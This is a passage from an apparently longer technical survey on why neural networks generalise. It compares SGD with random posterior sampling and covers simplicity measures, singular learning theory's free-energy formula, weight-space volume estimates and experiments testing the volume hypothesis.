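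Mingard and colleagues measured this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. In their main experiment, they trained a ReLU network with two layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They repeated the training a million times from new random weights, stopping each run once the network labelled every training image correctly. They identified each trained network's function by its labels on 100 test images, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions that fit the training data. The frequency of each function over the million runs is an estimate of its probability under SGD.

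Guess and check can't supply the other probability, because random weights would almost never fit 10,000 images. The researchers used a Gaussian process instead. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint bell curve, and there is a formula for how the outputs correlate. Fixing the outputs on the training images gives a new bell curve for the test images, from which a computer can sample cheaply. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples and counted the functions. (This version of the method asks the training outputs to match the target values −1 and 1, which is stricter than asking for correct labels.)

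The two sets of frequencies agreed well. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. For a given function, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is small compared with how widely probabilities vary between functions, since the average is about 10^(−30).

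In this experiment, the bias was strong enough to outweigh the far greater number of functions that do badly on the test images. More than half of the 10^30 functions make between 47 and 53 errors on those images, and only about one in 10^25 makes three or fewer, yet the functions drawn averaged fewer than two. Errors on different images were close to independent, though some images were much harder than others. This kind of independence was a necessary assumption in the previous section's example of random test records.

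The researchers found similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and a small set of radar measurements, and with convolutional networks and a network designed for text, though it was looser in many of these cases. This may be partly because most of the experiments used a different loss, for which the researchers had to approximate the Gaussian-process probabilities. The method can't handle test sets much larger than about 100 examples. Doubling the size roughly squares the number of runs needed, because each function becomes much rarer.

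Mingard and colleagues suggest that gradient-based training could match random sampling because a function that occupies a large volume of weight space will usually also have a large basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends at that function. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, the path training takes has comparatively little effect on which function it finds. They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, where the shapes that random genetic sequences produce most often are also the ones evolution tends to find first.

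This explanation predicts a worse match when the volumes differ less, and the match was worse when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws, but for only 24.3% of the trained networks. So about three quarters of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the random draws.

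### Optimisers and batch sizes

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser or the batch size, so any effect they have comes from training itself. Mingard and colleagues compared four variants of SGD (Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta) on the digits. All four gave probabilities that correlated well with those of the Gaussian process. But Adam and Adagrad were noticeably more like each other than like RMSprop and Adadelta, which also resembled each other.

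With Adam, the average test error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Making the steps four times larger at a batch size of 512 brought the error down to 2.14% and made the probabilities of the most common functions very similar to those for batches of 128. With squared error as the loss, larger batches reduced the error instead.

Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. That seems fair when explaining why the network generalises at all, since guessing would give 50% error and all these settings give less than 3%. But the effects matter in practice, because a smaller batch can cut the error by more than half. The experiment also didn't test inputs unlike the training images, where the differences could be larger.

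### The limits of very wide networks

The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network. In the wide networks of these experiments, training leaves most weights close to their starting values, and most of the learning happens in the last layer. The output is linear in that layer's weights, so the network behaves much like the cubic, for which SGD from a random start samples exactly from the posterior. We should therefore expect some agreement between SGD and the Gaussian process here, but it may not hold for networks whose earlier layers change a lot.

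On the yes-or-no functions, Mingard and colleagues found that even networks with layers only 40 units wide closely matched the Gaussian process. But the 2021 paper mentions an experiment in which Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences from SGD when they sampled finite-width networks instead of using the infinite-width formula.

Many practical networks rely on feature learning, meaning changes in their earlier layers. Mingard's 2025 thesis gives the example of a five-layer convolutional network trained on the digits. When its earlier layers were frozen at their random starting values, the last layer needed about 1,000 inputs from the layer before it to fit the training data, but 20 were enough when all layers were trained.

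The thesis also repeats the comparison for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the photographs used in the memorisation experiment. SGD and the Gaussian process had similar overall accuracy, but their probabilities for individual functions matched much less well than on the digits, and they often classified different images correctly. For example, the Gaussian process misclassified two test images about 75% of the time, while the trained network misclassified them about 5% of the time. Mingard concludes that the prior alone can't explain how such networks generalise.

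Even on the digits, methods with similar accuracy can differ in the functions they find. The neural tangent kernel, a mathematical model of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, had an average error of 1.69%, between those of the Gaussian process and SGD. But the functions it found in ten million samples accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

### A random draw or the most probable function?

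When the two probabilities match, SGD behaves like a random draw from the posterior. On the digits, one function with a single error had about half the probability under both methods. If training always chose the most probable function, every run would have ended there, but about half of the runs ended at other functions, with frequencies roughly in line with their posterior probabilities.

The match isn't perfect, though. Mingard's thesis describes a function's probability under the optimiser as roughly its posterior probability raised to a power a little above 1, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the power were 1.2, for example, a function ten times more probable than another in the posterior would be about 16 times more probable after training. Training of this kind still draws functions at random, but it tends to favour the most probable ones more strongly than the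 posterior does.

In chaotic networks the bias can be much stronger. Mingard trained five-layer tanh networks on the digits with Adam and compared them with the matching Gaussian processes. The table also includes the earlier results for ReLU networks.

| Network and training labels | Average test error after training | Average test error of a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, true labels | 1.88% | 1.61% |
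| ReLU, 20% of labels randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% |
| Tanh, σ = 1, true labels | 0.29% | 0.23% |
| Tanh, σ = 5, true labels | 9.81% | 41.0% |

At σ = 5, a random draw is only slightly better than guessing, but the trained network gets about 90% of the images right, so training doesn't simply inherit the poor prior. The Gaussian process helps explain why. Each draw from it consists of an average prediction, shared by all draws, plus random noise that grows with σ. The noise flips many labels in any single draw, but a majority vote over many draws for each image cancels it out. That vote has an error of about 10%, close to the trained network's. Mingard's explanation is that gradient steps strengthen the main patterns in the data fastest, so the noise left over from the starting weights matters less over time.

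As with the random test records, the most likely label for each image is a good predictor of what training returns for the chaotic networks, but a typical draw from the posterior is not.

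## Are simplicity, short description and large volume the same thing?

The experiments on random networks scored simplicity by how well a list of outputs compresses or by how smoothly a picture varies, and those scores mostly agreed. But researchers use at least five measures of simplicity, and these can rank the same solutions differently.

| Measure | A function is simple if | What can change the score of the same function |
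|---|---|---|
| Program length | a short program computes it | the programming language |
| Circuit size | a few logic gates compute it | the kinds of gate allowed |
| Weight norm | small weights compute it | scaling one layer up and the next one down |
| Smoothness | similar inputs get similar outputs | the definition of "similar" |
| Volume | many weight settings compute it | the architecture and the prior on weights |

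The parity function on seven yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. One line of code or a circuit of six "exclusive or" gates can compute it. But no function on these inputs is less smooth, because changing any single input flips the output. A function whose 128 outputs are set by coin tosses is smoother, because changing one input flips the output only about half the time, but a program for it will usually have to contain the whole list of outputs.

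Program length and circuit size can also differ as measures of simplicity. A short program could decide whether White can force a win from a chess position by trying every continuation, but it would take far too long to run, and nobody knows of a small circuit for the task. A standard network performs a fixed number of steps for each input, so it may be unable to compute a rule whose short program takes a long time to run.

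The same function can have different weight norms (here, sums of squared weights), depending on how the weights are set. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 1. Multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but raises the sum of squares from 2 to 100.01. The number of adjustable parameters is also an unreliable measure of simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter, α. Yet for any number of points, there is some set of that size that these curves can split into two groups in every possible way.

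Even two measures of smoothness can disagree. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) made the activation function progressively smoother in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. One measure adds up how much the output changes as one image gradually blends into another. The other compares the model's sensitivity to coarse features with its sensitivity to fine detail. In one version of CLIP, the first measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 throughout, while the second rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42, indicating a stronger preference for simple functions.

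### How singular learning theory measures volume

Of the five measures, volume bears most directly on what a random draw returns. The most developed mathematical account of it is singular learning theory, due to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Take a setting of the weights at which the loss has a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, V(ε) behaves like

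c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m, a whole number called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. Three cases with two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1, show how λ reflects the shape of the low-loss region.

| Loss above the minimum | Low-loss region | λ | Shrinkage as ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
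| a² + b² | A small disc | 1 | 100-fold |
| a² | A strip, since b has no effect | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| a²b² | A cross | 1/2 (with m = 2) | about 6-fold |

The solutions form a cross when a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. If either weight is zero, the other can take any value.

A model is called regular if different weights always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction from the minimum, as in the first row. With d weights, λ is then d/2. Networks are singular, meaning that they have flat or nearly flat directions, a property called degeneracy, so λ is usually below d/2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, describes λ as a measure of a model's effective local complexity. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026)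 points out that λ, unlike the peak of a probability density, stays the same when we write the weights in a different form.

### The free-energy formula

So far, the posterior has included only weights that fit the data perfectly. With noisy data, the posterior density of each setting w is instead proportional to its prior density times e^(−nL_n(w)), where n is the number of training examples and L_n(w) is the average loss per example, with loss defined as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The integral of this product over a region is Z_n, and the region's free energy is F_n = −log Z_n. The region with the lowest free energy has the largest share of the posterior.

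Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state Watanabe's formula as

F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows,

where w₀ is a best setting of the weights. The first term is the total loss at that setting, and the second is a penalty for occupying little volume. The logarithm arises because n examples can't clearly distinguish settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. The region that counts therefore has a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

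Suppose region A has a loss of 0.3 and λ = 2, while region B has a loss of 0.2 and λ = 10, so B is more accurate and A is more degenerate. The comparison below assumes that m is 1 and the remainders are equal.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 25.0 | A, about 40 million to 1 |
| 100 | 39.2 | 66.1 | A, about 450 billion to 1 |
| 500 | 162.4 | 162.1 | B, about 1.3 to 1 |
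| 1,000 | 313.8 | 269.1 | B, about 3 × 10^19 to 1 |

A wins at first because it occupies more volume. But the difference in total loss grows in proportion to n, while the difference in the volume penalty grows only in proportion to log n, so B overtakes A at about 497 examples. If the remainders differed by 5, the crossover would move by about 60 examples.

When two regions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel and the gap becomes (λ_A − λ_B) log n. The region with the smaller λ then gains a larger share of the posterior as n grows. *Patterning* (2026), a paper on shaping what networks learn through their data, calls this internal model selection.

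The formula describes the posterior. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes a network in training as constantly trying to minimise free energy, but this follows only if training samples from something close to the posterior. Levine's invitation to mathematicians, *Math for AI safety* (2026), leaves the question of which of the many fitting algorithms training selects to further research.

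Another limitation is that the formula holds as n, the number of training examples, goes to infinity. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so log n is only 10.8. In a network with over a million weights, differences between the remainders could easily matter more than differences in λ log n. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues for a language that relies less on the infinite-data limit. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* gives an example with many neurons in which the leading term of the free energy is an integral over the distribution of neurons. This term isn't a rational number, whereas λ must be.

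The learning coefficient also depends only on the loss for inputs like the training data. Two settings that agree on those inputs count towards the same volume even if they behave differently on all other inputs, as the variants at the end of the coin-toss section did. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning that also covers other kinds of input. The bound draws on algorithmic information theory, which, unlike standard singular learning theory, doesn't assume unlimited data.

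### A longer program with a lower learning coefficient

In a regular model, every weight adds 1/2 to λ, so a model with a low λ has few weights and therefore a short description. In a singular model, a part of the computation can be essential and still add less than 1/2, and the clearest example is a computation that corrects its own errors.

Imagine a machine that reads a program from a tape of 120 symbols. The model's weights are the chances of misreading each symbol, and the perfect setting has them all at zero. Suppose the loss is proportional to p², where p is the probability of a wrong output. (The log loss behaves like this near the minimum if the labels contain some noise.)

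The first program uses 100 symbols and reads each one once. Any misreading ruins the output, so p is roughly the sum of the 100 chances of misreading a symbol. To keep the loss below ε, each chance has to stay below about ε^(1/2), so each used symbol adds 1/2 to λ. The 20 unused symbols add nothing, so λ is 50.

The second program reads each of those 100 symbols three times and takes a majority vote, using the other 20 symbols to run the voting. A vote fails only if at least two of the three readings are wrong, and the probability of that is about three times the square of the chance of a single misreading. The chance of misreading each of the 100 symbols can therefore rise to about ε^(1/4), so each adds only 1/4. The 20 symbols that run the voting are unprotected and add 1/2 each, for a total of 25 + 10 = 35.

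The second program is 20 symbols longer, but its λ is lower by 15. With 1,000 examples, the λ log n term favours it by a factor of 1,000^15, or 10^45. Both programs give the same outputs when read correctly, so the term favours a more robust way of computing the same function.

One reply is that statisticians have long known that Bayesian methods favour short descriptions, up to constants, but the standard proofs assume a regular model and so don't cover neural networks. A stronger reply is that the example concerns a machine with a tape, not a neural network, and nobody has shown that training favours computations that correct their own errors. Some language models have backup components that take over when others fail, which is consistent with such a preference but could have other causes. The example shows that λ and program length can disagree, but not how often they do in trained networks.

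### Description length in the network's own language

We can also keep the link between volume and description length by changing the language of the description. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, imagine a sender and a receiver who share a network architecture. The sender first describes a model and then uses that model's predictions to compress the data. The code for each model has length

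log (total volume of weight space / volume of weights that give nearly the same predictions).

A model that occupies a large volume gets a short code, because the sender can specify its weights less precisely. If the tolerance for "nearly the same" shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the message exceeds the ideal length by λ log n, plus smaller terms. Volume and description length match here only because Urdshals and colleagues based the code on volume. In such a code, the longer program on the tape would have the shorter description.

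They also tested whether λ predicts how far real models can be compressed. For Pythia, a family of open language models, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values and recorded the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a wide range of training steps, this number increased linearly with the estimated λ, with R² = 0.98 for the models they plotted (1 is a perfect fit). Other tolerances and other ways of compressing gave broadly similar results. However, the linear fits leave out some training steps, the estimates of λ depend on several settings of the method, and nobody knows the true values for models of this size.

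Troiani and Murfet connect λ to programs in general. Among the random programs behind the universal prior is one that contains a description of the network architecture and its prior. It chooses weights at random, to ever greater precision, and prints data drawn from the resulting model. Troiani and Murfet prove that its probability of printing any given dataset is within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of Z_n. The universal prior includes this program, so

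−log (universal probability of the data) ≤ F_n + a constant.

The constant is mostly the program's length, and it doesn't grow with the data. So if a network can fit some data with low free energy, the data also have a high universal probability, which corresponds to a short description. The reverse isn't always true. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but any network we could train on its output may predict it no better than it would predict coin tosses.

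### Measuring volume in trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume around individual trained networks. They moved the trained weights in a random direction and measured how far they could go before the network's behaviour changed noticeably. They usually set the threshold at 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the change in output probabilities. They repeated this in many directions and used the distances to estimate the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in the region where behaviour stays nearly the same.

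For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate was 1 in 10^360,000,000. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe about 4.5 million times in a row. As a description length, it is nearly 40 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. Either the method greatly underestimates the volume, or many of the trained weights are far outside the range where random draws usually fall.

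Without a correction, random sampling is very likely to underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Distances are raised to a power equal to the number of weights, so a few very long directions can account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that the Adam optimiser already collects. They can tell that this helps because the method very rarely overestimates the volume by much, so a larger estimate is almost always more accurate. But they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volume.

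Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute figures. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version that was also rewarded for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended in a smaller region. It had occupied the larger region for much of training, until about 30,000 steps, around the time the losses on ordinary held-out images and on the separate set diverged strongly from each other.

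At small thresholds, the measured volumes shrank with an exponent of d/2, as they would in a regular model. Published estimates of λ are well below d/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the estimates differ because they measured changes in behaviour rather than the loss used in singular learning theory, and because their prior on the weights limits how much volume flat directions can contribute. The two approaches may therefore rank networks differently.

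The researchers think training in real networks probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. They find it more plausible that training chooses between separate regions roughly in proportion to their volume, but favours some parts within each region. Their measurements fit that view but don't test it directly, because one function may occupy many separate regions and the method measures only one.

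### More data, smaller regions

If larger regions generalise better, we might expect solutions found with more data to occupy larger regions. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) tested this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* by training networks on different amounts of data and measuring each solution's volume on the same small training set. Their method is similar, but it counts all weight settings with a loss below a threshold, usually 0.1, and samples 500 directions.

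When measured on a training set of 60 handwritten digits, solutions trained on only those 60 images occupied much larger regions than solutions trained on all 60,000. The solutions trained on 60 images labelled 67.5% of test images correctly, and those trained on 60,000 labelled 97.7%. Volume correctly predicted which kind of solution training on 60 images would find, but the solutions in smaller regions were much better. Adding data shrank the large regions around poor solutions until the better solutions occupied the largest regions left.

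For image data, the longest distance to the edge of a region fell as a power of the dataset size. Ten times as many images of digits reduced it by about a third, and ten times as many CIFAR-10 images reduced it by more than half. Even a reduction of a third makes the volume about 10^18,000 times smaller for every 100,000 weights.

Smaller regions don't always go with better generalisation. Adding mislabelled images shrank the regions more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones, and made the networks generalise worse. With the dataset fixed, smaller batches and an optimiser designed to find flat regions both led to larger volumes and better accuracy. How volume relates to generalisation therefore depends on whether the data or the optimiser causes the difference in volume.

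Grokking is a more difficult case for equating volume with simplicity. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it does well on test data. Fan and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while the measured volume fell steadily. Earlier research had found that networks trained on this kind of task learn a compact rule based on its cyclic pattern, and that their descriptions become less complex. The later solution therefore seems simpler, yet it seems to occupy less volume.

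The later solution could still have a lower learning coefficient, λ. Suppose one region's volume is ε^10 and another's is 10^(−30) × ε^2. At ε = 0.01, the first is 10^14 times larger, but at ε = 0.000001, the second is 10^18 times larger. λ describes the limit of very small ε, while Fan and colleagues used one threshold, 0.01 for this task. They also measured single regions, and many small regions could together hold more volume than one large region. They suggest this explains why, in modular addition and a task of separating points on a spiral, training on larger datasets sometimes found solutions that weren't in the largest regions, although the differences were comparable to the variation between random seeds.

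### Why should simplicity help?

Even with an agreed measure, we would still need a reason why simple solutions predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning don't supply one. Under the classical theorems, training error is a good guide to error on new data if the class of functions has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels, however complicated the functions themselves are. A class of ten functions, each with a program a million bits long, gets the same guarantee as a class of ten functions with short programs.

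The recent explanations start from the fact that training is more likely to produce some fits than others. They describe this as a preference for simple functions, and conclude that the networks generalise because simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step because they know of no theorem for a single function equivalent to the classical ones, which cover only classes of functions. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

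The best reply is a theorem that does apply to individual functions. Fix a prior P over a list of functions before seeing the data. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−nε). For each function f, set

ε = (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / n.

If f's error is above this value, the chance that f fits the data is at most δ × P(f). The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that this happens for at least one function on the list is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list that fits the data has an error no higher than its own ε.

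In the toy prior with 1,000 equally weighted levels (a = 1), a function of 20 bits has a probability of 2^(−20)/1,000. If it fits 1,000 examples, then with 99% confidence its error is at most 2.5%. For a function of 1,000 bits, the limit is 70%, which is nearly useless. The theorem is also consistent with the memorisation experiments. Random labels are unlikely to match any function with a high prior probability, so the theorem gives almost no guarantee about the networks that fit them.

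But the proof never uses the fact that the favoured functions are simple. If we had given one particular 1,000-bit function the same probability as the 20-bit one before seeing the data, it would have had the same 2.5% limit. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* similarly argues that the result doesn't depend on defining simple rules as short ones, although it seems to. It also asks why choosing the simplest theory should work better than choosing the one with the fewest occurrences of the letter "e".

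Sterkenburg and colleagues answer the reply in much the same way. These bounds are tight only if some function that fits the data has a high prior probability, and whether one does depends on the learning problem. They consider several reasons why real data might meet this condition. The world might be simple, people might collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns available, or particular fields, such as photography, might have structure that suits particular networks. They don't think any of these yet adequately explains why real data would meet the condition.

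The reply shows that a theorem can link a single function's prior probability to its error. But the guarantee depends on the prior matching the task, so simplicity still isn't a general explanation. The priors of networks with ordinary starting weights seem to match the task of classifying handwritten digits. The priors of chaotic networks match it much less well, even though they also favour individual simple functions over individual complex ones.

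Applying the theorem to large networks requires a usable estimate of P(f), and the volume of a single region is a poor substitute. If P(f) were 10^(−1,000,000), the error bound for 50,000 training images would be 4,600%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that some bounds based on compressing trained networks are informative, but those too depend on the real data having enough structure for a compressible network to fit them.

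## Do random networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones?

One test is to collect random weights that fit a training set and compare their performance on new images with that of networks SGD trained on the same examples. This is more direct than measuring the region around one trained network, which doesn't show how a random network that fits the data would perform. Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this comparison in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022) to argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume than those that generalise badly. SGD would then generalise mostly because it is likely to land in the larger part, and any bias of its own towards particular solutions would matter little.

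The hypothesis is that a typical interpolator predicts well and that SGD adds little to this. Experiments have mostly supported the first claim and given conflicting results on the second. Fan and colleagues point out that both claims concern the total volume of all good solutions, not the size of any single region.

### Guess and check with a few images

Chiang and colleagues used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with somewhat more than 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two classes of image, given between 2 and 32 training examples. The researchers used guess and check, drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. They needed small training sets because the number of guesses this method requires grows exponentially with the number of examples. Labels chosen by coin toss would all be correct about once in 65,000 attempts for 16 images and about once in 4.3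 billion for 32.

The random networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models. The same LeNet can fit the training examples and still get the entire test set wrong, but random sampling rarely found networks that generalised badly.

However, Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks only within narrow ranges of training loss. Two networks can both label every training image correctly and still have different losses, because more confident correct answers lower the loss. In the slides for a talk on the study, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledges that SGD would do much better if the networks weren't grouped by loss, because most of the random networks had higher losses. This weakens the case for the second claim, because the high-loss networks are the typical interpolators, and the comparison largely left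 them out in favour of the few random networks with losses as low as SGD's.

For larger training sets, the researchers used gradient-free searches. One changes a single weight at a time, and another tries random changes near the best solution so far. The networks they found also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. Chiang notes that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. These searches move step by step, as SGD does, so they may also be biased towards certain solutions.

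### A better starting point for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the original choice of starting weights had lowered SGD's accuracy. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that fit all 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and guess and check 82.8%. With a more suitable starting range, SGD averaged 96.3% while guess and check stayed about the same, so the random networks made more than four times as many errors as the trained ones.

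Starting weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its outputs are large too. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, large outputs make the loss and its gradient very small, and SGD almost stops changing the weights. Engineers usually avoid this with Kaiming initialisation, which draws smaller weights in layers where each unit has more inputs.

The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class has the highest output. The different uniform ranges therefore give the same posterior over functions, yet SGD's accuracy rose by almost 13 points when the range changed. This is strong evidence that, with so few examples, the optimiser affects which function training finds.

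The same property of ReLU networks complicates any comparison by loss, because scaling up the weights of a network that fits all the training data can bring its loss as close to zero as we like. To correct for scale, Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by a product of the layers' weight norms, while Peleg and Hein divided them by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image. Among random networks with the same corrected loss, wider ones look better under the first method and worse under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no correction.

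By that measure, extra width helped networks trained with SGD but made little difference to random networks. This held for LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks, on pairs of digits and on photographs of birds and ships. The share of random weights that fit the data also stayed constant as the networks got wider. Extra depth always made the random networks worse, while the SGD-trained networks either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture, at least with training sets of up to 32 examples.

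They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks made no training errors, but their loss could still fall. In almost every case, further training improved their test accuracy, and they ended up much like networks that SGD had trained from an ordinary start. Some of SGD's advantage may therefore come from continuing to train after training error reaches zero. Mingard and colleagues, who found a closer match between SGD and random sampling, stopped each run at that point.

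Continued training doesn't explain the whole advantage, though. After one pass through the data, the networks trained with SGD had losses similar to those of the random networks, but still did better on new images when Peleg and Hein compared networks with equal loss.

### Counting solutions with the Wang-Landau algorithm

For larger training sets, estimating volume requires a method that doesn't rely on randomly drawing a network that fits the data. Physicists face a similar problem when they want to know how many arrangements of a material's atoms have a given energy, which they call the density of states. *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm to calculate the density of states* (Wang and Landau, 2001) introduced a method that can estimate these numbers even when they differ by many orders of magnitude.

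Suppose we want to know how many arrangements of 100 coins have each possible number of heads. We could turn over one randomly chosen coin at a time and record the number of heads after each step. But this walk would stay near 50 heads, and we would see all heads only about once in 10^30 steps. The Wang-Landau algorithm corrects for this by making the walk reluctant to enter common levels. If g(E) is the number of arrangements at level E, a proposed move from E to E′ goes ahead with probability

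min(1, g(E)/g(E′)).

The correction allows every move to a rarer level but blocks most moves to much more common levels. For example, with 100 coins, 100 arrangements have 99 heads and 4,950 have 98. From 99 heads, the uncorrected walk moves down to 98 heads 99 times as often as it moves up to 100. The corrected walk moves down only twice as often as up. In the long run, it spends equal time at every level.

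We don't know g in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during the walk:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 at every level, and choose a factor f, usually e (about 2.718).
2. Propose a small random change, and accept or reject it using the current estimates.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current level by f and add one to that level's count of visits. This makes the walk less likely to return to levels it has visited often.
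4. When every level has at least 80% of the average number of visits, reset the counts, replace f with its square root and continue.
5. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

The final estimates give the relative sizes of the levels. Wang and Landau checked the method on a 32-by-32 grid of magnetic spins, for which the exact numbers are known. The logarithm of the estimate was off by 0.035% on average.

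In a neural network, each arrangement is a setting of the weights, and the levels can be combinations of training and test accuracy. Among settings with no training errors, the test accuracy with the largest volume is that of a typical interpolator. The algorithm needs the test labels to sort settings into levels, so it is a method for measuring volume, not for training.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022) used the method on a small network that separates points on a spiral. Among weight settings with no training errors, those that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better. Peleg and Hein found that deeper networks did worse on images.

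### When typical solutions did better than SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), which *npj Artificial Intelligence* published in April 2026. They treated the weights like the positions of atoms in a molecular simulation and used a variant of the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. They call the logarithm of this volume the entropy, so their high-entropy networks are the typical ones for a given training loss.

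These typical networks generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD. In one experiment, a network with 362 weights learned to recognise handwritten digits from 250 images. At the same training loss, a typical setting of the weights scored about 76% on new images, compared with 68% for SGD. The advantage shrank as the networks became wider.

The result supports the claim that good solutions occupy most of the volume. But SGD didn't behave like a random draw here either. Its score was eight points below the typical one, so the optimiser's influence made generalisation worse in this network.

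### Binary networks with up to 600 images

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues had used many more. Pakman and colleagues tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, with 30, 300 and 600 training images divided equally among ten classes.

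Every weight in their networks was either −1 or +1, so measuring volume meant counting weight settings. The base model had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. A deeper model had an extra convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many units in its hidden layer, which gave it 151,862 weights.

The walk flipped three to nine weights at a time. To save computation, the researchers covered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a range about ten points wide, which they chose by trial and error to include the peak. Several walks ran in parallel over overlapping parts of this range and sometimes exchanged networks, which made the whole range easier to explore. The longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps in each walk.

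The number of interpolators fell steeply on both sides of the peak, so nearly every random interpolator had a test accuracy close to the value at the peak. The peaks became sharper as the training sets grew.

The researchers compared these peaks with the results of gradient-based training. Gradient descent needs weights that can change gradually, so they used BinaryConnect, which adjusts a real-valued copy of each weight and uses only its sign when the network runs. They trained some networks on small batches (SGD) and others on the whole training set at every step (full-batch gradient descent).

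With 30 MNIST training images, the base model's typical interpolator scored 28.5% and SGD scored 55.9%. With 600 images, they scored 75.0% and 81.7%. The table shows gradient training's lead over the typical interpolator in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | SGD's lead, 30 images | SGD's lead, 300 images | SGD's lead, 600 images | Full-batch lead, 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
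| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 11.5 |

### Does SGD's lead disappear with more data?

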